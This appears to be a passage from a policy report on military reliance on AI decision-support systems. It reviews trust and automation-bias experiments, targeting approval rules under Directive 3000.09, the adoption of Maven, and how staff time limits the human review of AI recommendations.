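Cadets also changed their answer more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when testing was described as still under way (4.6 per cent). These rates combine human and AI advisers, whom the cadets treated almost alike. The public switched at nearly the same rate under both descriptions. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, without explanation, so the contrast between the two descriptions is safer to use than the exact rates.

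Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one, and the cadets' only evidence of the testing was the researchers' statement. A supplier who exaggerated its test results could influence them in the same way.

### A machine's advice and an analyst's

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied how military personnel decide whether to approve a strike, a decision closer to those made in a headquarters. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, they built a detailed replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. They then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

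*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike threatened high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, and disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, although press reports of strikes being approved within seconds in Gaza had led many people to expect it. Shereshevsky notes that this is a single study with clear limitations.

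The comparison shows which source people preferred, but not whether they trusted either source too much. Suppose officers approve 90 of 100 strikes that analysts recommend and 80 of 100 that the software recommends. They are more averse to the software, but if 40 of its recommendations are wrong, they have still approved at least 20 bad strikes. And if the software is less reliable than the analysts, approving fewer of its strikes is good judgement. As with the logs of units A and B, telling these cases apart requires separate approval rates for right and wrong recommendations.

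Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay gives the size of the gap, and with samples this large, even a small one can be statistically significant. If each experiment had about 1,000 participants, half advised by software and half by analysts, and each participant judged one strike, a gap of about six percentage points would be enough. That would matter less to a commander than a gap of thirty points.

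### Labels that made no detectable difference

In a 2024 Australian experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested whether AI labels change the decision to shoot (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each of 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon and watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger approached friendly troops with either a firearm or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone. The gunner could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels that imitated those of a vision AI, and half of the labels were wrong.

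After the first 54 cadets showed no response to the labels, the team blurred the video for the remaining 27, expecting them to need more help. A fuller report, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues' *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, gives the share of correct decisions:

| Label on the screen | Clear video | Blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
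| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The report attributes these figures to one of its two series of clips, but their averages match its overall rates for both series. When the video was blurred, cadets did slightly better with wrong labels than with right ones, almost certainly by chance. The labels had no statistically significant effect in any of the researchers' four models.

A small effect could still exist. With clear video, cadets did 2.7 percentage points better when the labels were correct than when they were wrong. The result for each type of label comes from about 216 decisions, so the 95 per cent range for the difference runs from roughly 5 points worse to 11 points better. The experiment was too small to rule out an 11-point improvement, which would be valuable to an army.

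The cadets could have used help with one series of clips, which included an oddly shaped camera. When the video was clear, the stranger wore military clothing and the labels were wrong, the model estimates that cadets decided correctly 94 per cent of the time if he held a rifle but only 32 per cent if he held the camera. By that estimate, they would have shot someone holding the camera about two-thirds of the time. Because the model estimates one average effect of labels across all clips in a series, it can't show whether a correct label helped with the camera in particular.

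Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets hesitated to shoot. They report that, with clear video, cadets were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have fired. That is hard to reconcile with the camera result. The percentages make more sense as the shares of decisions to hold fire and decisions to fire that were right. If so, nearly a third of the shots were at people who posed no threat.

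Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets ignored the labels because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong, and because people prefer what they can see for themselves. Many cadets said that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. That was reasonable in this experiment, because when there are two possibilities, a label that is right only half the time is no more informative than a coin toss. A cadet who ignored all the labels therefore had well-calibrated trust, although the same habit would be harmful with a good system.

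With blurred video, the cadets reported that 37.7 per cent of correct labels had influenced their decision positively and that 45.2 per cent of wrong labels had influenced it negatively, but their decisions showed neither effect. They were also highly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones.

### What senior officers say would earn their trust

A survey can reach people who are too senior or too busy for a laboratory study. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services will choose their generals and admirals. In his article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Lushenko says that nearly 100 responses were usable and calls them a convenience sample, meaning people he could reach rather than a representative group.

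Each officer read nine descriptions of the Army using a new AI technology in a large war. Nine features varied randomly across the descriptions, including the AI's precision, its purpose, the civilians killed and the soldiers saved. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1. Because the features varied independently, he could estimate how much each one affected trust.

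The officers' trust averaged 0.70 for AI with maximum precision, 0.62 with substantial precision and 0.59 with moderate precision. It averaged 0.68 when humans shared control and 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. The officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes. All five scores are above the neutral midpoint of 0.50, and the 0.11 gap between maximum and moderate precision is less than half a point on the original scale.

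Civilian deaths had a much larger effect. Trust averaged 0.47 for descriptions with the most civilian deaths, 0.31 lower than for those in which the AI killed at most two civilians. Saving more soldiers raised trust. A high contribution to the mission also raised it, but only by about 0.05 compared with a medium contribution. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, and US regulation raised it by nearly as much. Whether the technology operated on land, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did whether China or Russia also had it.

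These effects partly depend on the choices Lushenko offered. The gap between almost no civilian deaths and a very large number is much wider than the gap between moderate and maximum precision, so the results don't prove that officers care three times as much about civilians as about precision. The descriptions also told officers how the operation had turned out, whereas a commander deciding whether to rely on a recommendation doesn't yet know how many civilians will die. The ratings are therefore closer to approval of an outcome than to trust before a decision.

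Lushenko's paper concerns "strategic-level" decisions, such as those made in a war room, but its survey described technology used by forces in battle. He argues that officers probably weigh similar considerations at every level. That is plausible for concerns about civilian deaths, but less plausible when the technology is software that drafts a plan, which doesn't directly kill anyone and has no obvious "precision".

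Trust also seems to vary with rank or age. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially if those systems contributed a lot to the mission. A force that tests only senior officers may underestimate how much its lieutenants will trust the same software. Distrust doesn't necessarily stop officers from authorising a system, as Lushenko argued in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023).

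### Why reliability can lower vigilance

People can become worse at catching a system's mistakes when it makes fewer of them. Kahn and colleagues cite David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review of experiments on automation bias, published in a medical informatics journal. People made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was consistently highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

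Part of the reason is the effort of checking. If a program is wrong once in ten times, a user who checks everything finds an average of one error per ten checks. If it is wrong once in a hundred times, the user does about a hundred checks for each error found, and after some weeks may only glance at the screen. Users also see too few errors to learn what one looks like. If the software does the whole task, they may lose the skill they need to judge it, as the Patriot officers did with tracking aircraft.

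The loss of vigilance can cancel out the improvement in the software. Suppose a staff handles 1,000 reports. The old program makes 100 errors, and the staff, who know its faults, catch 95 per cent of them. The new program makes only 10, but the staff have grown used to its being right and catch 20 per cent:

Old program: 100 errors × 5% missed = 5 errors in orders

New program: 10 errors × 80% missed = 8 errors in orders

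The new program is ten times as accurate, yet more errors get past the staff. They would have to catch more than half of its errors to let fewer through than before. These numbers are invented. A large enough gain in accuracy will outweigh any loss of vigilance. If the new program made only four errors, for example, it would be better even if nobody checked it.

Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If a supply program is nearly always right and an error means a late delivery, a clerk's time is better spent on other work than on checking every line. In a strike, one unnoticed error can kill a family, so it may be worth making a hundred checks to find it.

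### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Participants | Decision | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets and 702 civilians | Is this aircraft hostile? | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians | The aversion figure includes trials with nothing to reject |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve this strike? | Fewer approvals for AI than for human analysts, until participants got more detail | Approval rates alone don't show who was right |
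| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Shoot this person? | No detectable effect of labels | Small sample, and labels were wrong half the time |
| Lushenko | Nearly 100 senior US officers | How much do you trust this AI? | Civilian deaths had the largest effect | Ratings of imaginary systems with known outcomes |

Military participants did not simply follow the AI's recommendations in any of the experiments, which is evidence against the claim that soldiers inevitably defer to machines. Officers at the American war colleges trusted AI less when more civilians died, and Israeli personnel were likewise most reluctant to follow it when a strike threatened civilians.

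The studies differ on whether people treat a machine differently from a human. West Point cadets changed their minds about equally often in response to either, while Israeli personnel preferred human analysts. The stakes may explain this difference. The cadets were classifying pictures of aircraft in an exercise where mistakes harmed no one. The Israelis were approving strikes for which they might expect to be held accountable, and a human analyst can share the blame for a bad strike in a way that software can't.

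The timing of the advice probably matters as well. Kahn and colleagues asked participants for their own answer before giving any advice. People who have committed to an answer have a reason to defend it, which protects them from bad advice but also makes them slower to accept good advice. In a headquarters, the software's label is often on the map before an officer has formed an opinion. The cadets might have followed wrong advice more often if they had seen it before giving their own answer.

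The accuracy of the advice is the most important detail for a buyer. In the West Point and Australian experiments, the advice was right about half the time, and participants received only a few pieces of it, so they could not grow complacent after months of correct output. The low rate of over-trust at West Point and the lack of any effect in Australia are therefore weak evidence about how people would treat a classifier that has been right 98 per cent of the time for months. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the AI right 80 per cent of the time in future experiments, which would be more realistic but would require many more trials to see enough errors.

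### What the experiments leave out

The experiments were too short to test the effects of wartime fatigue. The median time for the West Point survey was 12 minutes, and the Australian session lasted about 20 minutes. Some Australian participants found the 20-second clips too slow to feel urgent. Lushenko notes that his survey doesn't reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. These studies can't show whether a tired officer might accept more recommendations to save effort, or might fall back on habit and ignore the software.

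A high volume of decisions has a similar effect on attention. Tests with ten aircraft or twelve clips can measure a careful decision, but not the three-hundredth decision of a night. In Palantir's figures for Maven, a planner has fourteen seconds per strike, about as long as a cadet had to look at one aircraft. But the planner has to continue for hours and may have several documents to read for each target.

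The participants also worked alone. Cadets have no staff under them, and no participant had a superior officer in the room who had already accepted the software's answer. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. A survey of individuals would miss the resulting errors because they would come from the orders rather than the operator's psychology. Kahn and colleagues also call for studies of sergeants, mid-career officers and other services, since their results come from one academy.

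None of the studies measured errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own design, and the other studies also asked participants about cases already presented to them.

Three of the studies used no working AI. At West Point the advice was a line of text, in Australia the labels were imitations, and the war-college officers rated imaginary systems. This gave the researchers good control over what participants saw, but it limits how far the results apply to the language models now in Maven. People can easily dismiss a wrong label on a phone if they can see the phone. But a language model can write a page of plausible reasons for a wrong conclusion, and the officer may have no picture to compare it with.

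### What training and explanations changed

None of the four studies randomly assigned soldiers to training, so none can show that training caused better decisions. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's courses on AI and high-stakes decisions may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets differed from the public in other ways too. They were much better at the task, 72 per cent were men against 43 per cent of the public, and they took part three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the opposite was true of the public.

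The regression offers little support for AI education as the explanation. The cadets still did better after controlling for knowledge of AI, attitudes towards it and practice scores, none of which had a significant effect on who followed wrong advice. The cause might be military training in general, the kind of student West Point selects, or greater effort by people who expect to do such work. An academy could test whether AI education helps by teaching an AI course to half a class in the autumn and the other half in the spring, and testing both halves at Christmas.

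The content of training may matter more than whether soldiers receive any. The Patriot crews had plenty of training, and it taught them to trust the software. The Australian cadets got a ten-minute briefing that included a warning about wrong labels, and may have discounted the labels as a result. A general message to trust or distrust AI can raise or lower people's trust as intended, but it doesn't help them tell a good recommendation from a bad one. To learn that, they need to practise with both good and bad recommendations and find out afterwards which were which. The West Point cadets received feedback only in the practice rounds, before any advice appeared.

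The evidence on explanations is stronger, because the Israeli researchers compared responses with and without extra information. More detail removed the preference for human analysts and, according to the abstract, led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. Sunstein and Reisch (2023) found a similar effect among civilians in *Do People Like Algorithms?*. After reading a very brief account of the data behind an algorithm, many people switched from preferring a human to preferring the algorithm. The account didn't show that the algorithm was right, so a short description can apparently increase trust without evidence that the trust is justified.

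Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective explanations got people to think critically about the AI's output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple, or that took too much mental effort, could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. If a system flags a suspected rocket launcher, for example, an analyst can check an explanation that links to the drone film and the radio intercept, but not one that says only that the vehicle "matches known launcher characteristics".

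An explanation that makes users accept more recommendations can do good or harm. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and an explanation raises acceptance of both kinds by 20 percentage points. Users then follow 16 more right recommendations and four more wrong ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the explanation helps. But if following a wrong recommendation is ten times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the explanation does more harm than good, because the four extra mistakes add 40 units of harm while the 16 extra successes prevent only 16. Before fielding an explanation feature, testers should give all users the same mix of right and wrong recommendations, show the explanation to half of them, and keep the feature only if it does more good than harm when wrongful strikes are weighted by their severity.

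## Giving the system a place in the chain of command

Even if a classifier passes its tests with crews who catch most of its mistakes, the commander still has to decide what it may do. Those orders determine how dangerous its errors are. The same wrong label that takes a minute to correct when an analyst checks it first may kill someone if it goes straight to an artillery battery.

### Search, nominate, recommend, act

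A commander can give the system four functions: searching for launchers, nominating one as a target, recommending how to attack it, and attacking within limits that people set in advance. Each successive function moves the last human check further from the original evidence.

| Function | Who approves the result | What the unit should log | Evidence that would justify a wider role |
|---|---|---|---|
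| Search | Image analyst | Alerts, and a sample of film that produced none | Few missed launchers in the present season and terrain |
| Nominate | Intelligence officer | The evidence for the target and any other explanation of it | Outside reviewers agree with the nominations |
| Recommend | Commander, or an officer with delegated authority | The options, the choice and the reasons | Staff reject bad recommendations that testers have planted |
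| Act | Commander, in advance, by fixing the area, time and type of target | Every attack, including those the system broke off | Operational tests against an enemy who adapts |

The commander also has to say who may override the system. It makes sense to let many people stop it but only a few restart it. An analyst who sees children near the truck should be able to halt a nomination without asking anyone, while only the targeting officer should be able to revive it. Tired staff will accept more recommendations if accepting one takes a click and rejecting one takes a written explanation, whatever the policy on human judgement.

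Responsibility for errors is harder to assign. The president's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, keeps commanders, directors and agency heads responsible at every level, according to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft. The memorandum establishes who answers to the public, but investigators also have to find out what went wrong. An analyst may have approved a label without looking at the film. The commander may have given the analyst only fourteen seconds to look. The programme office may have known that the classifier failed in snow and told neither of them. Punishing the analyst would not change the time limit or make the programme office report known failures.

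A good log helps investigators tell apart the possible causes of a bad decision. It should record the software version, the data the system received, what the user's screen showed, and how long the user looked at it before deciding. Viewing time is easy to collect, and if most approvals came within four seconds, users probably weren't reviewing them properly.

Commanders should require more evidence to widen an AI system's role than to narrow it. Hundreds of correct labels may justify moving a classifier from searching for targets to nominating them, but a single error of a new kind, such as labelling an ambulance a launcher, is enough reason to move it back until someone understands the cause.

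They should also decide task by task, because a system's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it will do a particular task. The defence commentary *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites tests by the research group METR in which the model Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task on all six attempts. Yet it twice failed a ten-second task, although a model from three years earlier had managed it.

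Sweeney (2025), in *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, suggests starting with tasks that are simple in principle but tax a busy person. In one example, four aircraft are guarding another when their refuelling tanker moves. At least two must stay on guard while the others fly to the tanker and back, so somebody has to recalculate when each pair must leave. Software can do this quickly, and a pilot can check the answer against a fuel gauge. Sweeney adds that the first use of a new fuel-planning tool shouldn't be on a transoceanic flight. The same applies at headquarters, where staff can use a program for some months to recommend where to send spare parts before they use it to recommend strikes.

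### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US military has a formal approval process for the fourth function, at least for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called 3000.09, requires two senior reviews of most autonomous weapons. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

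That approval requires realistic tests that give enough confidence that the weapon works against an enemy who takes countermeasures. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or request more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. The services must also establish training, doctrine and tactics for it. If the algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon must go through both reviews again.

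The directive is less strict than many people assume. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a person must approve every shot. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, calls the wording deliberately loose. The directive also exempts some weapons from senior review, including those that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment. The exemption also covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

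Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones. It urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and to limit waivers.

For command software, the directive's most important provision is its exclusion of systems that aren't weapons. If the division's classifier were built into a drone that attacks whatever the classifier labels a launcher, the drone would need senior approval twice. If the classifier instead sends its labels to a headquarters, where an officer approves each one in four seconds, the directive doesn't require any senior review of the classifier, even though the risk of mistakenly attacking someone driving a farm lorry may be much the same.

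These rules may soon change, because NSPM-11 required an update to the directive by September 2026. News outlets had reported no new version by early December. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach. The legal journal Just Security argued that the directive needs tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Congress may also act, since a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

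The organisation is changing as well. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed the command in October and that two months later its planners issued deadlines for setting it up. A commander preparing to field an autonomous weapon therefore needs to check the current text and who now signs the approval.

### How the 18th Airborne Corps adopted Maven

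The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began in 2020, to work out how to fit Maven into its targeting. It had no directive explaining how to do this. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco for CSET, describes the process. The exercises started small and grew to include live fire and other services. Developers watched soldiers use the software during the exercises and changed it in response.

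Repeated exercises, unlike a single demonstration, let the developers fix problems that soldiers reported, such as a symbol that was hard to find, and see at the next exercise whether the fixes worked. Soldiers also learned how the system behaved while mistakes were still harmless. The organisers of an exercise know where the targets are, so they can tell the staff what the software missed, which the staff may never find out in war.

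The corps also benefited from having commanders who wanted the system. They could ask for changes to the software and also change the staff's procedures to suit it. Most units don't have that freedom, or a team of engineers on site.

Sweeney similarly proposes that the Air Force post AI engineers to ordinary squadrons. They would pass operators' complaints to developers and "red-team" the operators by looking for ways people misuse a tool or believe it too readily. Sweeney argues from an imaginary engineer's career and from earlier industrial revolutions, so the 18th Airborne Corps is better evidence that such an arrangement can work. But the Corps is only one headquarters, and the developers it depended on had a commercial interest in the arrangement's success.

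### Twenty people and two thousand

In the corps's best-known result, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could reportedly match the efficiency of a cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Taken at face value, this means the software made each person about a hundred times as productive.

The two cells in the comparison did roughly the same kind of work at roughly the same rate, but almost everything else differed. The 2003 cell was fighting a war across a whole country, with real aircraft to schedule, real civilians to avoid and an enemy who moved. The later cell was in an exercise that its own army had designed. It also had nearly two decades of improvements in networks, sensors and computers, many of which had nothing to do with AI.

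The headcounts may not cover the same jobs either, and the ratio depends heavily on who is counted. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,500 of the 2,000 people did work that the exercise didn't require, such as planning air refuelling or assessing damage after a strike. The fair comparison would then be 500 people with 20, or 25 to 1. If 180 analysts, engineers and data specialists elsewhere also supported the 20 people at the screens, the ratio would fall to 500 to 200, or 2.5 to 1.

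Matching the speed of the earlier cell also does not show that the later one chose targets equally well. To isolate the effect of AI, the corps would need a blind-scored comparison of the same staff with and without Maven's AI functions. Until someone does this, the existing comparison is reasonable evidence that a small, practised staff can now process a great many targets, but it does not justify cutting a headquarters to a hundredth of its size.

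### Adoption from the top

The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, its website for commercial chatbots, very differently. Nichols describes a poster modelled on the old Uncle Sam recruiting posters, with the words "I want YOU to use AI," at the top of a Pentagon escalator. The site reached 1.5 million users in six months, about half of the department's roughly three million military, civilian and contract staff.

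Like Maven's user counts, this figure measures how many people use the site, not whether their trust in it is well calibrated. Every member of a unit could use it and over-trust it.

AI can also be widely used without being deeply adopted, because opening an account takes minutes while changing how a staff makes decisions can take years, as it did for the 18th Airborne Corps. According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has removed rules that had slowed AI down, but adoption is likely to stay within a few early-adopter offices unless the department builds up its policy, workforce and infrastructure. The commentary also raises the question of whether the department can evaluate AI systems before deploying them.

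Leaders haven't all sent the same message. In May 2026, during the poster campaign, the vice president told new Air Force officers not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*). His advice is compatible with the campaign, since officers can use a tool without deferring to it, but neither includes guidance on which recommendations a lieutenant should doubt.

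### Doctrine, training and permissions for agents

The question has become more pressing with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and other software to carry out a task in several steps. An agent can look up fuel stocks, write a supply request and send it, whereas a chatbot drafts the request for a person to send.

*Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Air Force's plans depend on leaders and operators becoming comfortable with such agents, which will take new doctrine, training and permissions. Doctrine would define what agents are for, and training would teach airmen to supervise them. Software can enforce permissions, but not doctrine or training. If a commander orders staff not to let an agent send requests, somebody may forget. An agent without access to the sending function can't send anything, even if its reasoning is persuasive or its user is careless.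 Permissions can also be narrow, so that an agent might be allowed to read all the division's fuel records and write drafts in one folder, but not to contact anyone.

The Air Force's senior enlisted leader, Chief Master Sergeant David Wolfe, promised to bring every airman to a baseline of AI literacy but had no start date, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF*. Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall thinks simulations and exercises will be key to operators' trust in drone wingmen, which fly alongside crewed fighters (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Kendall's approach is closer to what the 18th Airborne Corps did, and it gives airmen practice with a particular system, which a general AI literacy course can't.

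Nichols goes further and argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates. They would qualify agents on particular tasks, as they do soldiers, give them a mission and an intent, and see how they perform when out of contact. The commander would own all the authority and risk, because an agent can't be held accountable. The evidence comes from a hobby project in which Nichols has, since 2023, run dozens of agents on home computers in Maryland to find cheap AI hardware before scalpers can buy it. If an agent misjudges a graphics card, Nichols loses money.

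The task-by-task qualification is sensible, but the analogy with subordinates has a weakness. A sergeant can object to an unlawful or absurd order, and fears the consequences of a bad decision. Commanders rely on both when they delegate. With an agent, they have to rely instead on permissions, logs and a person who reviews the work.

Some suppliers expect that person's role to shrink. At an Air Force conference in September, Michael Hiatt of Epirus, which sells anti-drone weapons, said that humans would at first be inside the decision loop, but would eventually start the process and then stay outside it (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). Hiatt has a commercial interest, but the argument is strongest for defence against drones, because the crew may have only seconds to act and the target is a machine. Directive 3000.09 already exempts such defences from senior review if an operator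 supervises them. Without the operator, a gun would lose that exemption, though a weapon that only disabled a drone's electronics might qualify under the rule for non-lethal force. Neither the argument nor the exemptions apply to a headquarters that has forty minutes to decide whether to shell a village.

### Why units don't adopt what they receive

Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the research organisation GovAI, sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and the time that human oversight takes. Most of the examples concern drones, and Steckler expects software alone to spread more easily. But the obstacles of culture and integration apply to any system that a headquarters hands down.

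One of them is almost a controlled comparison. In 2006 an Army task force in Iraq called ODIN paired drones with Apache helicopters. It experimented constantly, upgraded its equipment and assigned aircraft according to the mission. Its brigade commander told Steckler that success rates rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. He was assessing his own idea, but the pilots seem to have shared his enthusiasm.

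From 2014 the Army tried to make such pairing standard, using the Shadow, a drone it already owned. The Shadow took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Pilots who were already busy also had to deal with its technical faults. Some units left it behind when they went to war because they had better ways to watch the enemy. The Army still kept the programme until 2025.

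Infantry units had valued the same drone when they used it only to look around, but one former operator told Steckler that the aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Whether the Shadow could be trusted depended on the job, and the Army had moved it to one it did badly.

New equipment can also arrive without doctrine for using it. The Replicator programme, which began in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous drones within two years. By its deadline in August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, and the units that received them got no new doctrine or organisation. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces, the captain of a US warship delayed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using the AI in combat. Steckler attributes this to the lack of doctrine and training.

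The word "barrier" makes these refusals sound like mistakes. Leaving the Shadow behind was good judgement, and the captain may have been right too, since a missile attack is a bad time to find out how an update behaves. Steckler recognises this in part, and wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and oversight without removing them. Whenever a unit declines to use a system, a useful first step would be to ask whether it has found a fault, lacks training or prefers the old way out of inertia.

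### How rank changes reliance

The Shadow programme lasted because senior leaders didn't hear about its problems. Steckler writes that the Army promoted people who went along and reported success, and gave junior leaders few ways to raise concerns. It named Steckler's squadron the top aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its dogged commitment to pairing Apaches with drones. These rewards gave ambitious officers a reason to speak well of the Shadow.

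Subordinates also learn from what leaders do. If a general accepts the software's target list without questions, the colonels will probably ask fewer questions the next day. If the general asks each morning to see the footage behind one recommendation, the colonels will start looking at footage themselves.

The military experiments on reliance tested people individually, so the best evidence on rank comes from civil aviation. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents in which crews had made errors. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. That pattern is consistent with first officers hesitating to correct captains, but it could also arise because captains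 take over in difficult conditions.

Copying can cancel the benefit of having several reviewers. Suppose that three officers check each recommendation, that any of them can stop it, and that each would notice half of the wrong ones:

Errors that pass if all three judge independently: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

Errors that pass if two of them copy the senior officer: 50%

In the second case, the headquarters has three signatures but only one review. British courts martial have long guarded against this problem by having the most junior member give an opinion first, so that nobody can defer to a superior's opinion. A targeting staff could do the same, or have each officer record a verdict before seeing the others'.

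Orders can force people to rely on software when none of them chose to. Some commanders do this directly, like the official who makes a team run every product through AI. A quota does it less visibly. If a staff has to produce 200 targets a day and can investigate only 50, it must accept the other 150 from the software without investigating them, even if every officer distrusts the software. Cutting the analysts who used to check the output has the same effect for longer.

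Orders can also make reliance better calibrated. A commander can require analysts to watch the full film after snowfall, or forbid moving a reserve on the basis of a forecast alone. These rules don't depend on anyone's feelings about the software, and they protect a junior officer who would otherwise have to contradict a colonel. RUSI considers organisational trust the hardest kind to achieve and arguably the most important. It wants commanders who understand AI systems well enough to question their output as well as work with them.

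### Delegating and centralised commands

Western armies generally favour "mission command", in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Under this approach, a brigade in the mountains could restrict a classifier that works well for a brigade in the desert. The division would have to tolerate different rules in different brigades, and some units would choose badly.

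A centralised command can have its best experts write one rule and apply it everywhere, but if that rule is wrong, every unit shares the mistake. Suppose that any rule has a 10 per cent chance of being badly wrong. If ten brigades choose independently, on average one of them has a bad rule, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If headquarters chooses for all ten, the average is still one, but there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten have a bad rule at once. Expertise at headquarters might reduce that chance to 5 per cent, which would halve the expected number of failures but still leave a 1 in 20 chance that every brigade fails together.

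AI may weaken delegation even in armies that believe in delegating decisions. A general can see the same truck as the drone crew on a shared map, and may be tempted to decide what to do about it.

China's armed forces are more centralised, and commanders share authority with political officers and Communist Party committees. One might expect such a system to welcome machines that follow instructions. Chinese leaders have long complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Software that helped with even two of these tasks would appeal to them.

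Chinese military writers are more doubtful than that suggests. For a 2024 CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick read 59 Chinese-language journal articles by officers, scholars and defence-industry researchers. Many of the writers worried that AI systems weren't trustworthy enough for war, and pointed to shortages of good military data and weaknesses in testing, sensors and networks. American officials make much the same complaints about their own forces. The articles show only what specialists are allowed to say in public, so we can't tell from them how Chinese units would treat an AI system's recommendation in battle.

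If a leadership doubts both its officers' judgement and its software's reliability, letting officers override the machine means relying on the judgement it wanted to replace. Forbidding overrides means that the people most likely to notice the machine's errors can't correct them. A commander in an army that delegates decisions faces a milder version of this choice with every inexperienced lieutenant.

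### The review budget

Any rule that a person must approve each recommendation has a cost in time, and a commander can calculate it beforehand. Suppose that three officers review recommendations during an eight-hour shift and do nothing else:

3 reviewers × 8 hours × 3,600 seconds = 86,400 seconds

At five minutes each: 86,400 ÷ 300 = 288 recommendations

With 1,000 recommendations: 86,400 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds each

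An officer with five minutes can watch a short clip, check the map for a school or hospital and ask an analyst one question, but an officer with 86 seconds can do perhaps one of these. In practice reviewers have even less time, because they eat, answer telephones and get tired. If they spend three-quarters of the shift reviewing, they can give five minutes each to 216 recommendations, or 65 seconds each to 1,000. If two officers must review every recommendation independently, those figures fall to 108 recommendations or about 32 seconds.

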